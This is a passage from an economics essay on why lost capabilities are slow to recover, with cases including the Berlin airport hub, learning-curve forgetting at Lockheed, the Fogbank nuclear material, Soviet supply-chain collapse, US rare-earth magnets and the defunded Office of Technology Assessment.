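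The explanation resembles Dixit's account of a firm that stays closed at a price at which it would once have stayed open. Suppose a hub costs €6 billion to build and is worth €10 billion in Berlin or €9 billion in Frankfurt. If division reduces Berlin's value to €2 billion, moving to Frankfurt gains €7 billion, more than the cost of building there. When reunification restores Berlin's value to €10 billion, moving back would gain only €1 billion. Redding and colleagues' estimates also suggest that moving back would not be worth the cost. They calculate that an extra 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion in total, even at a generous profit of €10 each. Berlin's planned new terminals, at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt, were expected to cost about €2 billion.

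Twelve years may be too short to rule out a return, since Frankfurt did not overtake Berlin until 1960. Berlin's traffic grew quickly afterwards and reached 33 million passengers in 2016, but low-cost airlines accounted for much of the growth, according to Frontier Economics (2018). DFS's *Air traffic at German airports* (2021) lists 13,674 flights at Frankfurt and 4,007 at Berlin in March 2021, although the pandemic made that month unusual. Air hubs are also a favourable case for the theory because they are expensive to build. Most of the studies of bombed cities that Redding and colleagues review found that the old pattern of population returned.

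Berlin lost something valuable when the hub moved, but there is little sign that German travellers as a whole did. On this evidence, the move looks like first-degree path dependence. It is very hard to reverse, but Frankfurt may serve the country about as well as Berlin would.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

A ratchet favours one direction, unlike the urn, in which either colour can win. Some people believe that government power works like a ratchet. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives reasons why institutions, like technologies, might be hard to change. People coordinate through expectations formed from past experience, and an organisation's channels and codes of communication resemble durable equipment. The evidence on institutions is thinner, though. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reject claims that private markets get locked in to inferior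 outcomes, but acknowledge that less is known about other settings.

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument for a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the US federal government gained powers during the world wars and the Depression and gave up only some of them afterwards. In an emergency the public demands action, and officials quickly create new agencies, taxes and legal powers. By the time the emergency ends, some of the agencies have staff and clients who defend them, and courts have accepted some of the powers. Higgs also stressed changes in ideology. People who have lived with a larger government come to regard it as normal and resist the next expansion less.

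Some emergency measures outlasted the emergencies that prompted them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act during the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the banks in peacetime. American employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 and still do.

But other powers ended. The US government took control of the railways in 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, after judges criticised their continued use. The judges were hearing the case of Clarence Willcock, a motorist who had refused to show his card to a policeman. Most of the remaining temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired in 2022 because Parliament had set a two-year limit.

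US federal spending rose from about a tenth of national output in 1940 to more than two-fifths in 1944, but by 1948 it was back to little more than a tenth. This fall counts against a simple version of the ratchet, but less against Higgs's version, because he was more concerned with the scope of government authority than with its budget.

Examples chosen after the fact cannot settle the matter, because governments also grow for other reasons. Sweden stayed out of both world wars but still built one of the world's largest public sectors. A better test would be to list every power that a government gained in an emergency, count how many were still in force ten years later, and check whether countries without such an emergency adopted similar powers anyway.

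A power may also survive because it is useful. Withholding makes income tax easier to collect, and a government without it might well introduce it in peacetime. Long survival also doesn't show that a measure is hard to remove. During the First World War, Britain restricted pub opening hours, partly to keep munitions workers sober. The rule that pubs in England close in the afternoon lasted more than seventy years, but Parliament ended it in 1988 with an ordinary act.

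## How skills are lost and relearned

Parliament could end afternoon closing with a single vote because landlords across England still knew how to run a pub. Restoring a skill that people have stopped practising takes more than a vote, because somebody has to learn it again. How difficult that is depends largely on what the last practitioners wrote down and whether any of them can still be consulted.

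### Experience that fades

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft factories needed less labour for each plane as they built more of them. Economists call this *learning by doing*. Wright's estimates became a rule of thumb: each doubling of a factory's total output cuts the inputs for the next plane by 20%. The rule gives a plane finished thirty years ago the same weight as one finished last week. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, finds this hard to believe of Boeing, where few workers from the early 1970s were likely to be still building 747s in the 1990s. He uses a formula in which experience fades:

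E′ = δE + q

L = A × E^(−s)

E is the factory's experience this month, measured in planes, and E′ is its experience next month. The factory keeps a share δ of its old experience and adds the q planes it has just built. L is the labour needed for one plane, A is the labour needed for the first, and s is about 0.32 if each doubling of experience cuts the labour per plane by 20%.

Suppose the factory builds two planes a month and keeps 96% of its experience from each month to the next. Its experience grows until the 4% it loses each month equals the two planes it adds, which happens at 50 planes' worth of experience. Labour per plane then stops falling, however long the factory continues at that rate.

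Suppose the factory now closes for five years. About 9% of its experience remains, the equivalent of 4.3 planes, and the first plane after the restart takes 2.2 times as much labour as the last one before the closure. If the factory returns to two planes a month, its experience recovers to the equivalent of 25 planes in about fifteen months, and labour per plane falls to 1.25 times the level before the closure. There is no tipping point in this example, and the skill returns once someone pays for the practice.

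But somebody has to pay for those expensive first planes. The firm in Dixit's model faced the same entry cost however long it had been closed. With forgetting, the cost of reopening rises with every year of closure, and so does the price at which the firm would reopen.

### How fast do organisations forget?

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour each one took. Over the first 112 planes, the hours per plane fell much as a standard learning curve predicts. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours per plane rose, even though Lockheed kept building planes.

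Benkard considers several explanations for the rise. A strike in late 1977 seems an unlikely cause, because Lockheed was building very few planes at the time and labour per plane reached its second peak more than two years later. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, labour per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output was high. Allowing experience to fade in his model reduced the unexplained variation by more than three-quarters. A version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, introduced in 1978, accounts for part of the rise, since he estimates that only about 70% of the work on the two versions overlapped.

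With both effects included, about 96% of experience survived each month, or 61% after a year. This estimate goes with a saving of 35 to 40% for each doubling of experience, much more than the usual 20% under Wright's rule. Combining the estimate with the 20% saving therefore understates the cost of a halt. The table shows the formula's results for all three rates.

| Length of halt | Experience left | Labour on restart if a doubling saves 20% | If it saves 35% | If it saves 40% |
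|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 6.1 times |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Lockheed never stopped for five years and made four planes even in its slowest year. The formula also breaks down for halts longer than about eight years. By then, experience equivalent to 50 planes has shrunk to the equivalent of one, which is where the model starts a new factory, and a factory that has lost all its experience should do no worse than a new one. Relearning therefore costs at most roughly what learning cost the first time, as long as everything else the first makers relied on is still available.

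"Forgetting" may be a misleading word, because a company can lose skills without any individual forgetting anything. Lockheed laid people off in slumps and often could not rehire them. Under the union's seniority rules, workers could also move into vacancies elsewhere in the company, and Benkard reports that a single opening could shift as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. A different contract might have preserved more experience. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, two economists who had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas later asked whether assembly-line workers forget at all when production slows, or whether other disruptions raise the cost.

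The other famous measurements come from the American yards that mass-produced Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that knowledge gained through production is lost quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a writer named Hidalgo, who puts the 1990 paper's estimate at 15 to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard would lose at least 85% of its experience within a year.

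Later work on the shipyards casts doubt on earlier estimates of both learning and forgetting. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that output per worker at one of the largest yards rose as equipment increased and quality fell, with more ships developing fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. Some of the apparent learning was therefore the result of extra equipment and lower quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used records from the National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships, and concluded that forgetting was much slower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate of forgetting as 3 to 6% a month. Both can be true if Thompson's estimates are a few per cent but too imprecise to rule out zero.

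A range this wide is not much use to a planner. Over a five-year halt, a yard that loses 15% of its skill a month would lose practically all of it, while one with no loss could start again where it left off. The L-1011 data are the most detailed, with a labour figure for every plane, but they come from one troubled programme at one firm.

### What the documents leave out

The learning curve also assumes that the factory can still make a plane that flies, and that only the cost has changed. But sometimes people follow the old instructions and the product doesn't work. Much of what the instructions leave out is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact and never fully write down. For example, a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and a novice who has only read about balancing will still fall off.

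The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge among physicists in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

Organisations now try to record what their experts know before they leave. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*, Janette Meacham describes how useful it is to take a hard problem to an older colleague who remembers a similar one from fifteen years ago and knows what to watch out for. Her team records interviews with employees who are about to retire. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes how Los Alamos films its experts for the same reason. These interviews probably capture a good deal, but they cannot capture what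 the experts never noticed.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States uses in some nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of one type and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a pilot plant for small test quantities was still standing.

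The agency recognised the danger at the outset. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. But the new plant was the first manufacturing facility built on the site in thirty years, and it opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. The agency also stopped work in the pilot plant after 2003, when it spent the money on other warheads, and resumed it in 2004. It had considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, in part because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In a review of an earlier programme, the agency had itself warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

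In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the date for the first refurbished warhead moved from September 2007 to September 2008.

A 2009 article from the Los Alamos laboratory, summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, gave the explanation. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the modern plant produced a purer material than the old one, and the warhead needed an impurity that the original Fogbank had contained. The makers of the 1980s had apparently not known that the impurity mattered, so they had no reason to write it down, and interviews with all of them before they retired might not have revealed it either. The staff of the 2000s had to change the process to restore the impurity.

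The NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a set of questions and answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says that the retirement of experienced staff only complicated the task of building a new plant. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a recipe. The agency had enough written records to reconstruct a process, but that process at first produced material it could not use.

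Successful production began in the spring of 2008, about eight years after the programme started. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing the production problems and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills so that these would not be lost too while production was being restored. The overrun was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion, but that excludes the spending originally planned for the new plant.

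GAO attributes the overrun mainly to bad management and notes that the plant's delay in opening almost exactly matches the warhead's delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise argues that poor planning did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained staff. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, which favours disarmament, goes further, claiming that Fogbank only needed "some emphasis". Advocates of a new warhead had used the episode to argue that old ones could not be maintained forever, so both sides had a stake in how serious the loss appeared.

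Although the criticism of management is convincing, the lost knowledge still mattered. A competent manager would have kept to the two years set aside for relearning, but the agency needed those years only because it had stopped making Fogbank.

### Can a technology be uninvented?

Long before the failed batches, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a whole technology could disappear in this way. They claim that designers rely on judgement they gain by working on real devices alongside experienced colleagues. If all such work stopped for a generation, the documents would survive, but the next designers would have to reinvent much of what the last ones knew.

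Part of their evidence is that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build an atomic bomb than the United States, which took about three years. Yet the Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb. Missing skill can explain only some of the delay, however, because both countries were recovering from a devastating war and had to build a large industry to produce the materials.

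A common objection is that later teams have an advantage over the pioneers because they know the thing can be done. Repeated failures won't lead them to suspect that it is impossible and give up, and they can ignore approaches that earlier teams found useless. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this, so they speak of uninvention only in a qualified sense.

The Fogbank case partly supports the objection. After the failures of 2007, the staff had good reason to keep looking because they knew the old material had worked. But that knowledge also made the agency overconfident, and it shelved the substitute for seven years.

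Nobody has tested the larger claim, because the weapons laboratories never stopped training designers. Gusterson (2005) calls the latest of three periods in their history "virtual", as computer codes have taken over much of the role of experiments. Designers kept practicing as the skill changed, so this history provides little evidence about what would happen after a complete break.

### Too few people to learn from

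A skill can also decline while people are still practising it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism for this in 2004. Every learner in his model tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most fall short, but a few surpass their teacher through luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill then changes in each generation by

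−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how much learners differ from one another, and N is the number of learners. A larger population has more chances of producing someone exceptional.

In the model, a skill that is hard to copy (α = 7, β = 1) holds steady at about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners it improves by 0.48 in each generation, and with 400 it declines by 0.43. An easier skill, with α = 5, needs only about 83 learners to hold steady. A population that shrinks from 1,000 to 400 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, without anyone deciding to give it up. If the population returned to 1,000 after ten generations of decline, the harder skill would take another nine generations to recover. The loss is reversible in the model, but recovery would take longer than a human lifetime.

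Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people on the island had a much smaller set of tools than the peoples across the strait. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that both practices had faded out thousands of years before contact. Henrich argues that the islanders lost these skills because isolation left them with too few people to learn from.

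Dwight Read, another anthropologist, objected in 2006 that Tasmanian tools were adequate for how people there got their food. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools generally depends more on the environment than on population size. If so, the Tasmanians may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them, and giving up a skill for good reason is not much of a loss.

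Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticized the model itself. It links population size to skill only under a condition they consider implausible, that learners find and copy the best practitioner in the whole population. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, so population size matters much less. Vaesen and colleagues also found that the model's predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

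Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism. The laboratory evidence is stronger. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. Players could see one another's results and choose whom to copy, so they learned more as people do in a modern profession than in a family camp. A trade with a dozen practitioners may well be at risk, whether its numbers fell through retirement, emigration or the expulsion of scientists. But the threshold of 616 comes from invented values of α and β, and nobody knows the real threshold for shipwrights or food inspectors.

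### When the recovery window closes

Relearning a skill is expensive but feasible when people can tell whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying after several failures. The Fogbank staff could test each batch, and they had the pilot plant, the records and a customer who was still willing to pay. Within a few years they discovered something that was not in any document.

People have only partly relearned how to read Inca khipu, which are records made of knotted strings. Hundreds survive in museums, but Spanish rule ended the training of the specialists who could read them. Scholars worked out the numerical knots a century ago because the sums on many of the strings add up, which confirms the reading. Other khipu seem to record something besides numbers, and scholars have no comparable way to check a reading of those. More money would pay for more guesses, but scholars couldn't tell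 which guess was right unless someone found a khipu with a reliable translation.

A living teacher can take the place of a test, and the teacher need not come from the community that lost the skill. By the 1970s, no Hawaiian could guide a canoe across the open ocean without instruments. Hawaiians turned to Mau Piailug, from the Micronesian island of Satawal, who navigated a replica voyaging canoe to Tahiti in 1976. Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian who studied with him, navigated the same voyage in 1980. Anyone who had looked only at Hawaii would have concluded that the skill had long been impossible to recover.

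The cost of relearning and the recovery window change on different timescales. Under the formula for experience, cost rises fastest in the first few years and then levels off near a beginner's cost. The supply of teachers may hardly change for decades and then run out within a few years, as the people who were young when the work stopped reach old age. A closure provides a date from which to measure these changes, but if people keep their jobs and leave the practice to a machine, as some users of AI may, the changes can begin without anyone noticing.

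A skeleton crew is a poor way to keep a product cheap, but it does preserve people who can show a newcomer what to do. If the factory that built two planes a month keeps going at a tenth of that rate, its experience eventually settles at five planes' worth, and each plane takes 2.1 times the old labour. That is hardly better than the 2.2 times after a complete halt of five years, but the figure will still be 2.1 after thirty years. The Fogbank pilot plant had only a few machines, but the staff who used it from 2004 learned that certain techniques significantly affected the quality of the material.

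## Why broken supply chains are slow to rebuild

A skeleton crew can preserve a factory's skills, but the factory cannot produce anything if the only firm that made its castings has closed. A factory needs suppliers, customers, finance and specialists at the same time, and each is worth little without the others. Economists call this *complementarity*. It slows recovery because each party has a reason to wait for another. The bank wants to see orders before it lends, the customer wants samples before it orders, and the factory cannot make samples until the bank lends.

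### The arithmetic of twenty suppliers

Suppose a factory needs 20 parts, each from a different supplier, and each supplier has a 90% chance of restarting after a long closure. If those chances are independent, all 20 restart only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). On average 18 of the 20 will restart, so the chain can look almost complete while the factory is still idle. Each supplier's chance has to be nearly 97% for the factory to have an even chance of getting all its parts.

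Having a second source helps more. If two suppliers could make each part, each with a 90% chance of restarting, the factory would get all 20 parts about 82% of the time. Even with one supplier per part, the odds are better than 12% if suppliers rely on the same bank or customer, because they then tend to restart together. The odds would reach 90% if either all of them restarted or none did. But the 12% figure also assumes that each supplier's chance is 90%, and it may be far lower if the supplier doubts that the other 19 will return.

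### How bargaining broke Soviet supply chains

In ten of the fifteen former Soviet republics, official output in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level. Some activity had simply gone unrecorded, but one study that adjusted for this still found a fall of 35% by 1994. Many economists had expected output to rise once central planning ended, because planning had been so wasteful. *Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) traces part of the fall to broken links between firms. Under planning, many firms had one supplier for each input, and officials forced that supplier to deliver. When planning ended, suppliers could refuse, and alternative suppliers did not yet exist.

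Suppose a product sells for 100 and passes through a chain of firms, each of which must make its part before it can agree a price with the next. A finished part has no other use, so each buyer can hold out to keep half of what it expects to receive from its own sale. The last bargain leaves the seller with 50, the one before leaves 25, and after five bargains the first processor can expect only 3.1. If the supplier of the raw material can get 4 elsewhere, it sells there, and the economy loses a product worth 100 and gets one worth 4. Contracts signed in advance would prevent this, but Russian courts enforced them poorly and many firms had few assets to seize.

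Bargaining can also fail because a buyer doesn't know what its suppliers could earn elsewhere. Some suppliers who ask for more are bluffing, so the buyer offers a price that most will accept and risks a single refusal stopping production. With four suppliers, total output in the model falls by a quarter when their outside opportunities range from nothing to the value of the old use. Output returns to its former level only when the top of that range has doubled. With a very large number of suppliers, output falls by half.

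Expectations alone can cause a firm to collapse. Suppose that key workers must decide whether to leave before they know what their colleagues will do, and that output per worker falls from 1 to 0.2 if anyone leaves. Over a range of outside offers, everyone will stay if they expect the others to stay, but most will leave if they expect the others to leave. A firm with plenty of cash could prevent this by promising everyone full pay whatever the others did. All of them would then stay, so the promise would cost nothing extra. Most state firms lacked the cash to do this, and workers had little reason to believe that their employer would still exist in a few years.

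### How much disorganisation explains

If broken links caused the fall in output, it should have been largest for products with many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this on 159 goods in nine countries, mostly between 1992 and 1994. They gave each sector a complexity score, which is low if one input dominates (0.34 for bread) and high if the sector uses many inputs in similar amounts (0.94 for medical equipment). Output fell further for more complex goods, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points for each standard deviation of complexity.

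That is a modest effect in a sample where output fell by 46% on average. The lower figure allows for the fact that in any recession people put off buying durable goods, which tend to be complex. But the score is crude. It ranks logging above railway equipment, and such errors would usually make a real effect look smaller.

Surveys of managers provide more direct evidence. In 1992, after Russia had freed most prices, 46% of Russian industrial firms said that shortages of materials limited their production, and around a fifth still said so in 1995. In Poland, the share of firms that blamed shortages of supplies or workers fell from 62% in October 1989 to 10% the following April. But by 1995 nearly two-thirds of the Russian firms reported a lack of money and almost half a lack of demand, so many would have struggled even with reliable suppliers.

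There are several rival explanations for the collapse in output. Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, attributes it mostly to the change in relative prices after governments stopped controlling them. A factory that had depended on cheap fuel might then be unprofitable even if its suppliers delivered on time. Price changes and disorganisation can both have reduced output. In Blanchard and Kremer's data, sectors whose costs rose fastest shrank more, but allowing for this did not weaken the effect of complexity. Iwasaki and Kumo, in *Transformational recession recovery*, pooled 3,279 estimates from 123 studies and found that inflation and regional conflict had strongly negative effects. Marin and Schnitzer (1999), in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, examined 165 barter deals in Ukraine and found that shortages of inputs and of finance each had an important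 effect on output. Disorganisation was probably a cause of the fall, though not the main one everywhere.

China's output rose during its own reforms. Blanchard and Kremer suggest this was because its industry was simpler and spread over many small factories, and because the government kept some delivery quotas in force.

They also thought it would probably be impossible to restore the old production networks in most of the former Soviet Union. New networks still formed. Konings and Walsh (1999), in *Disorganization in the process of transition*, studied 300 Ukrainian firms and found that disorganisation held back employment and productivity in firms inherited from the planned economy but had no such effect on newly founded private ones. Firms also set up business associations to coordinate production and trade. Recanatini and Ryterman (2000), in *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?*, think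 accounts like Blanchard and Kremer's leave out this response.

### Mountain Pass

The supply chain for rare-earth magnets outside China broke more slowly, mainly because of price. Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric car motors and many weapons. Different firms mine the ore, separate the chemically similar elements, turn their oxides into metal, and make the metal into magnets. A firm at any of these stages has few possible suppliers or customers.

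For decades the Mountain Pass mine in California was the world's leading source of rare earths. Chinese producers then undercut it, helped by lower costs, looser environmental rules and, at China's largest deposit, ore that miners were already digging for its iron. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after wastewater leaks, and the mine closed in 2002. American magnet making shrank to almost nothing in the same period, as production moved to China.

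In 2010 China cut its rare earth export quotas, and prices rose several times over. Molycorp, which owned the Mountain Pass mine, spent more than a billion dollars rebuilding it. Prices collapsed before the new plant was working properly, and the company went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas, an Australian competitor, survived the same slump with help from patient Japanese lenders who wanted a source outside China.

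New owners formed MP Materials and reopened the mine within a few years, but at first they sold its output to China because the United States had no working plant to separate it. Reopening the mine therefore left American magnet users as dependent on China as before.

Investors may not reopen or build capacity during a shortage if they expect prices to fall again. Suppose a new plant must earn $90 a kilogram to repay its investors, while established producers can sell at $60. If a crisis pushes the price to $150 but the plant takes three years to build, investors who expect the price to return to $60 by then will not fund it. Uncertainty also raises the price at which firms enter, as in Dixit's model, and Molycorp's bankruptcy gave investors a recent reason to be cautious.

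### A guaranteed price and guaranteed buyers

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths and for magnets containing some of them. Ford stopped one of its Chicago assembly lines for a week in May because it was short of magnets. An analyst quoted in *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal* said prices outside China had risen three- to fivefold since the controls began.

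That July the US Department of Defense made an agreement with MP Materials that covered several stages of the supply chain at once. The department bought a stake in the company and guaranteed it a price of at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. MP Materials agreed to build a second magnet factory, known as 10X, which would add 10,000 tonnes of capacity a year, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. The department agreed to ensure that military and commercial customers would buy everything the factory made in its first ten years. Two banks committed $1 billion in financing, according to the company's announcement in Magnetics Magazine, *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*.

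The agreement works like the promise of full pay in Blanchard and Kremer's model, since the mine, the factory and the banks no longer have to guess whether the others will go ahead. Unlike that promise, it can be expensive even if they all go ahead. When the market price is $70, the department pays the $40 needed to reach the floor. At the company's recent output of about 4,000 tonnes a year, that would come to $160 million annually. In the third quarter of 2026, when the market price was close to the floor, the payments came to only $8.1 million.

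Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) judged in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* that the deal could let MP Materials meet American defence needs for the foreseeable future and make American magnets competitive. Competitiveness is harder to establish while the price guarantee lasts, because the company does not have to survive at the market price.

### What had come back by late 2026

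Separation has recovered faster than magnet making. MP Materials (2026) reports that it produced 1,018 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium in the third quarter, 41% more than a year earlier. Mining was already well established, and its output fell by 3%. The company had no revenue from finished magnets in that quarter. Its magnet division earned $18.6 million, all from materials that other firms use to make magnets.

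The company's first magnet factory, in Fort Worth, Texas, shows how much of the delay came after the building was up.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| General Motors announces plans to buy the magnets | December 2021 |
| Construction begins | April 2022 |
| Trial production of magnets begins | January 2025 |
| First magnets from commercial equipment | late 2025 |
| General Motors finishes testing and approving the magnets | third quarter of 2026 |
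| First deliveries for sale | fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Magnet business reaches its full earning power | 2028 (forecast) |

MP Materials made its first trial magnets less than three years after construction began. The company then took nearly two more years to make a magnet that General Motors would pay for, although it was still bringing equipment into service for part of that time. The Evertiq article *MP Materials restores US rare earth magnet production* gives the company's January 2025 plan to start increasing output late that year towards about 1,000 tonnes annually. In its 2025 results, MP Materials (2026) reported only the first magnets from commercial equipment.

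General Motors agreed to buy MP Materials' magnets before the factory existed, but it still had to approve them and will switch to them gradually, which a bigger factory would not speed up. According to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026), the company's finance chief expects shipments to grow slowly while General Motors uses up existing supplies and introduces the new magnets one vehicle programme and plant at a time.

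The time it takes to train staff is harder to measure separately, because workers learned the process while engineers were adjusting the machines. Few Americans had recent experience of making these magnets, and such skills fade without practice. The company says its overheads rose mainly because it hired more people to expand beyond mining and separation. It will need many more workers for 10X, which has ten times the planned capacity of Fort Worth and is due to start commissioning in late 2028.

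The recovery is therefore partial, and it depends on one company that still had a net loss of $20.7 million in the quarter. That result included a one-time $31.6 million sale from inventory.

### Doing without the old chain

Carmakers can get electric motors without relying on a mine in California. BMW sells electric cars whose motors use coils of wire instead of permanent magnets, and Tesla said in 2023 that its next motor would contain no rare earths. Recycled material is another alternative to the mine, and MP Materials has agreed to supply Apple with magnets made from it.

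Users of rare earths adapted quickly after the crisis of 2010. The political scientist Eugene Gholz describes in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) how oil refiners managed with less lanthanum, magnet makers wasted less material, and some Chinese exporters evaded the quotas. He concluded that the market had reduced the threat long before new mines could replace Chinese supply. If recovery means the return of a function, users recovered much of what they had lost within a couple of years.

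Stockpiles give users time to make such changes. A firm with a six-month supply of magnets can keep going for a year if it halves its consumption. But a new motor has to be designed and tested, and it needs new suppliers. The maker of a fighter jet also can't change a part as freely as an oil refiner can change a catalyst. Substitution is easiest where the rare earth was only a convenience, so the users who remain after a shortage are likely to be those who find it hardest to replace.

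Orders from rare earth users may be too small to support a new mine. When users cut back after 2010, they helped lower prices, which helped bankrupt the mining company Molycorp.

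## Rebuilding dismantled public institutions

A government can start rebuilding a public institution by passing a law and funding it, without having to wait for customers as a mining company does. This may take only a few months, but the new office will have no staff who know the work. How much longer the rebuilding takes depends on which parts of the old institution survived.

### Seven parts, seven speeds

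Suppose a country closes its food inspectorate, and five years later a new government wants it back. Parliament can restore the inspectors' powers with a short act, or may not need to act if the old law is still in force. The next annual budget can pay for salaries and vans. But the former chief inspector, who knew which abattoirs neglected food safety, has retired. The laboratories that tested the samples have found other customers, and good applicants wonder whether the new inspectorate will outlast the next election.

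| Part | What restores it | Rough time once a government wants it back |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | a new act, or nothing if the old law still stands | none to two years |
| Budget | a vote in the annual budget | up to a year |
| Staff numbers | recruitment and vetting | one to three years |
| Records | access to an archive | weeks if somebody kept them, otherwise often never |
| Routines and experience | practice, preferably beside former staff | three to ten years |
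| Outside partners | new contracts | months if the partners survived, years if they closed |
| Reputation | good work, and surviving a change of government | five years to a generation |

These are rough estimates for an office of a few hundred people in a country whose civil service otherwise works. Some parts have to wait for others. Inspectors cannot develop routines until they are hired, and a laboratory won't reserve capacity until inspectors send samples. Reputation is the hardest to predict, because if an institution once abused its powers, people may distrust it long after its staff have changed. The estimates exclude the time before a government wants the institution back, which can be much longer than the rebuilding itself.

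### An office that exists only in law

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. By 1995 the office had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the American Physical Society. It had produced some 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That year a new Republican majority ended OTA's funding in a drive to shrink the government, but left the law establishing it in force. Congress could therefore revive the office just by funding it again.

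Members of Congress have tried many times to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey, tried for ten years, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 223 to 179 against an amendment to provide $2.5 million for the office. In 2019 the House passed a bill with $6 million for it, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final act left the money out. In May 2025, 34 representatives asked for $6 million again, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The office of Mark Takano, who led the request, later told the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) that it was looking forward to reintroducing legislation.

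An appropriation would only start the process of rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress would have to appoint a board with members from both parties and both chambers, the board would choose a director, and the director would hire analysts and find an office. The old reports are still available online, but the people who wrote them have scattered, and an analyst who was 35 when OTA closed in 1995 turned 66 in 2026.

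Part of OTA's work has moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO began with a pilot study of border technology in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. OTA released about 50 reports a year at its height, but that count included shorter papers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that opinions differed on whether GAO's work was as good as OTA's.

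In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated technology office, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. By 2020, Congress had still not given GAO explicit legal authority for technology assessments. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (July 2026) would make the office permanent. The successor's funding has also been insecure. A House committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding in June 2025, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law.

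A partial replacement can make the original harder to revive. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO. It did not evaluate reviving OTA because it believed Congress had made clear that it preferred GAO. One of the review's panelists told Congress that a revived OTA might lack lasting support after lawmakers had consistently chosen not to fund it for 25 years.

### The agency that came back

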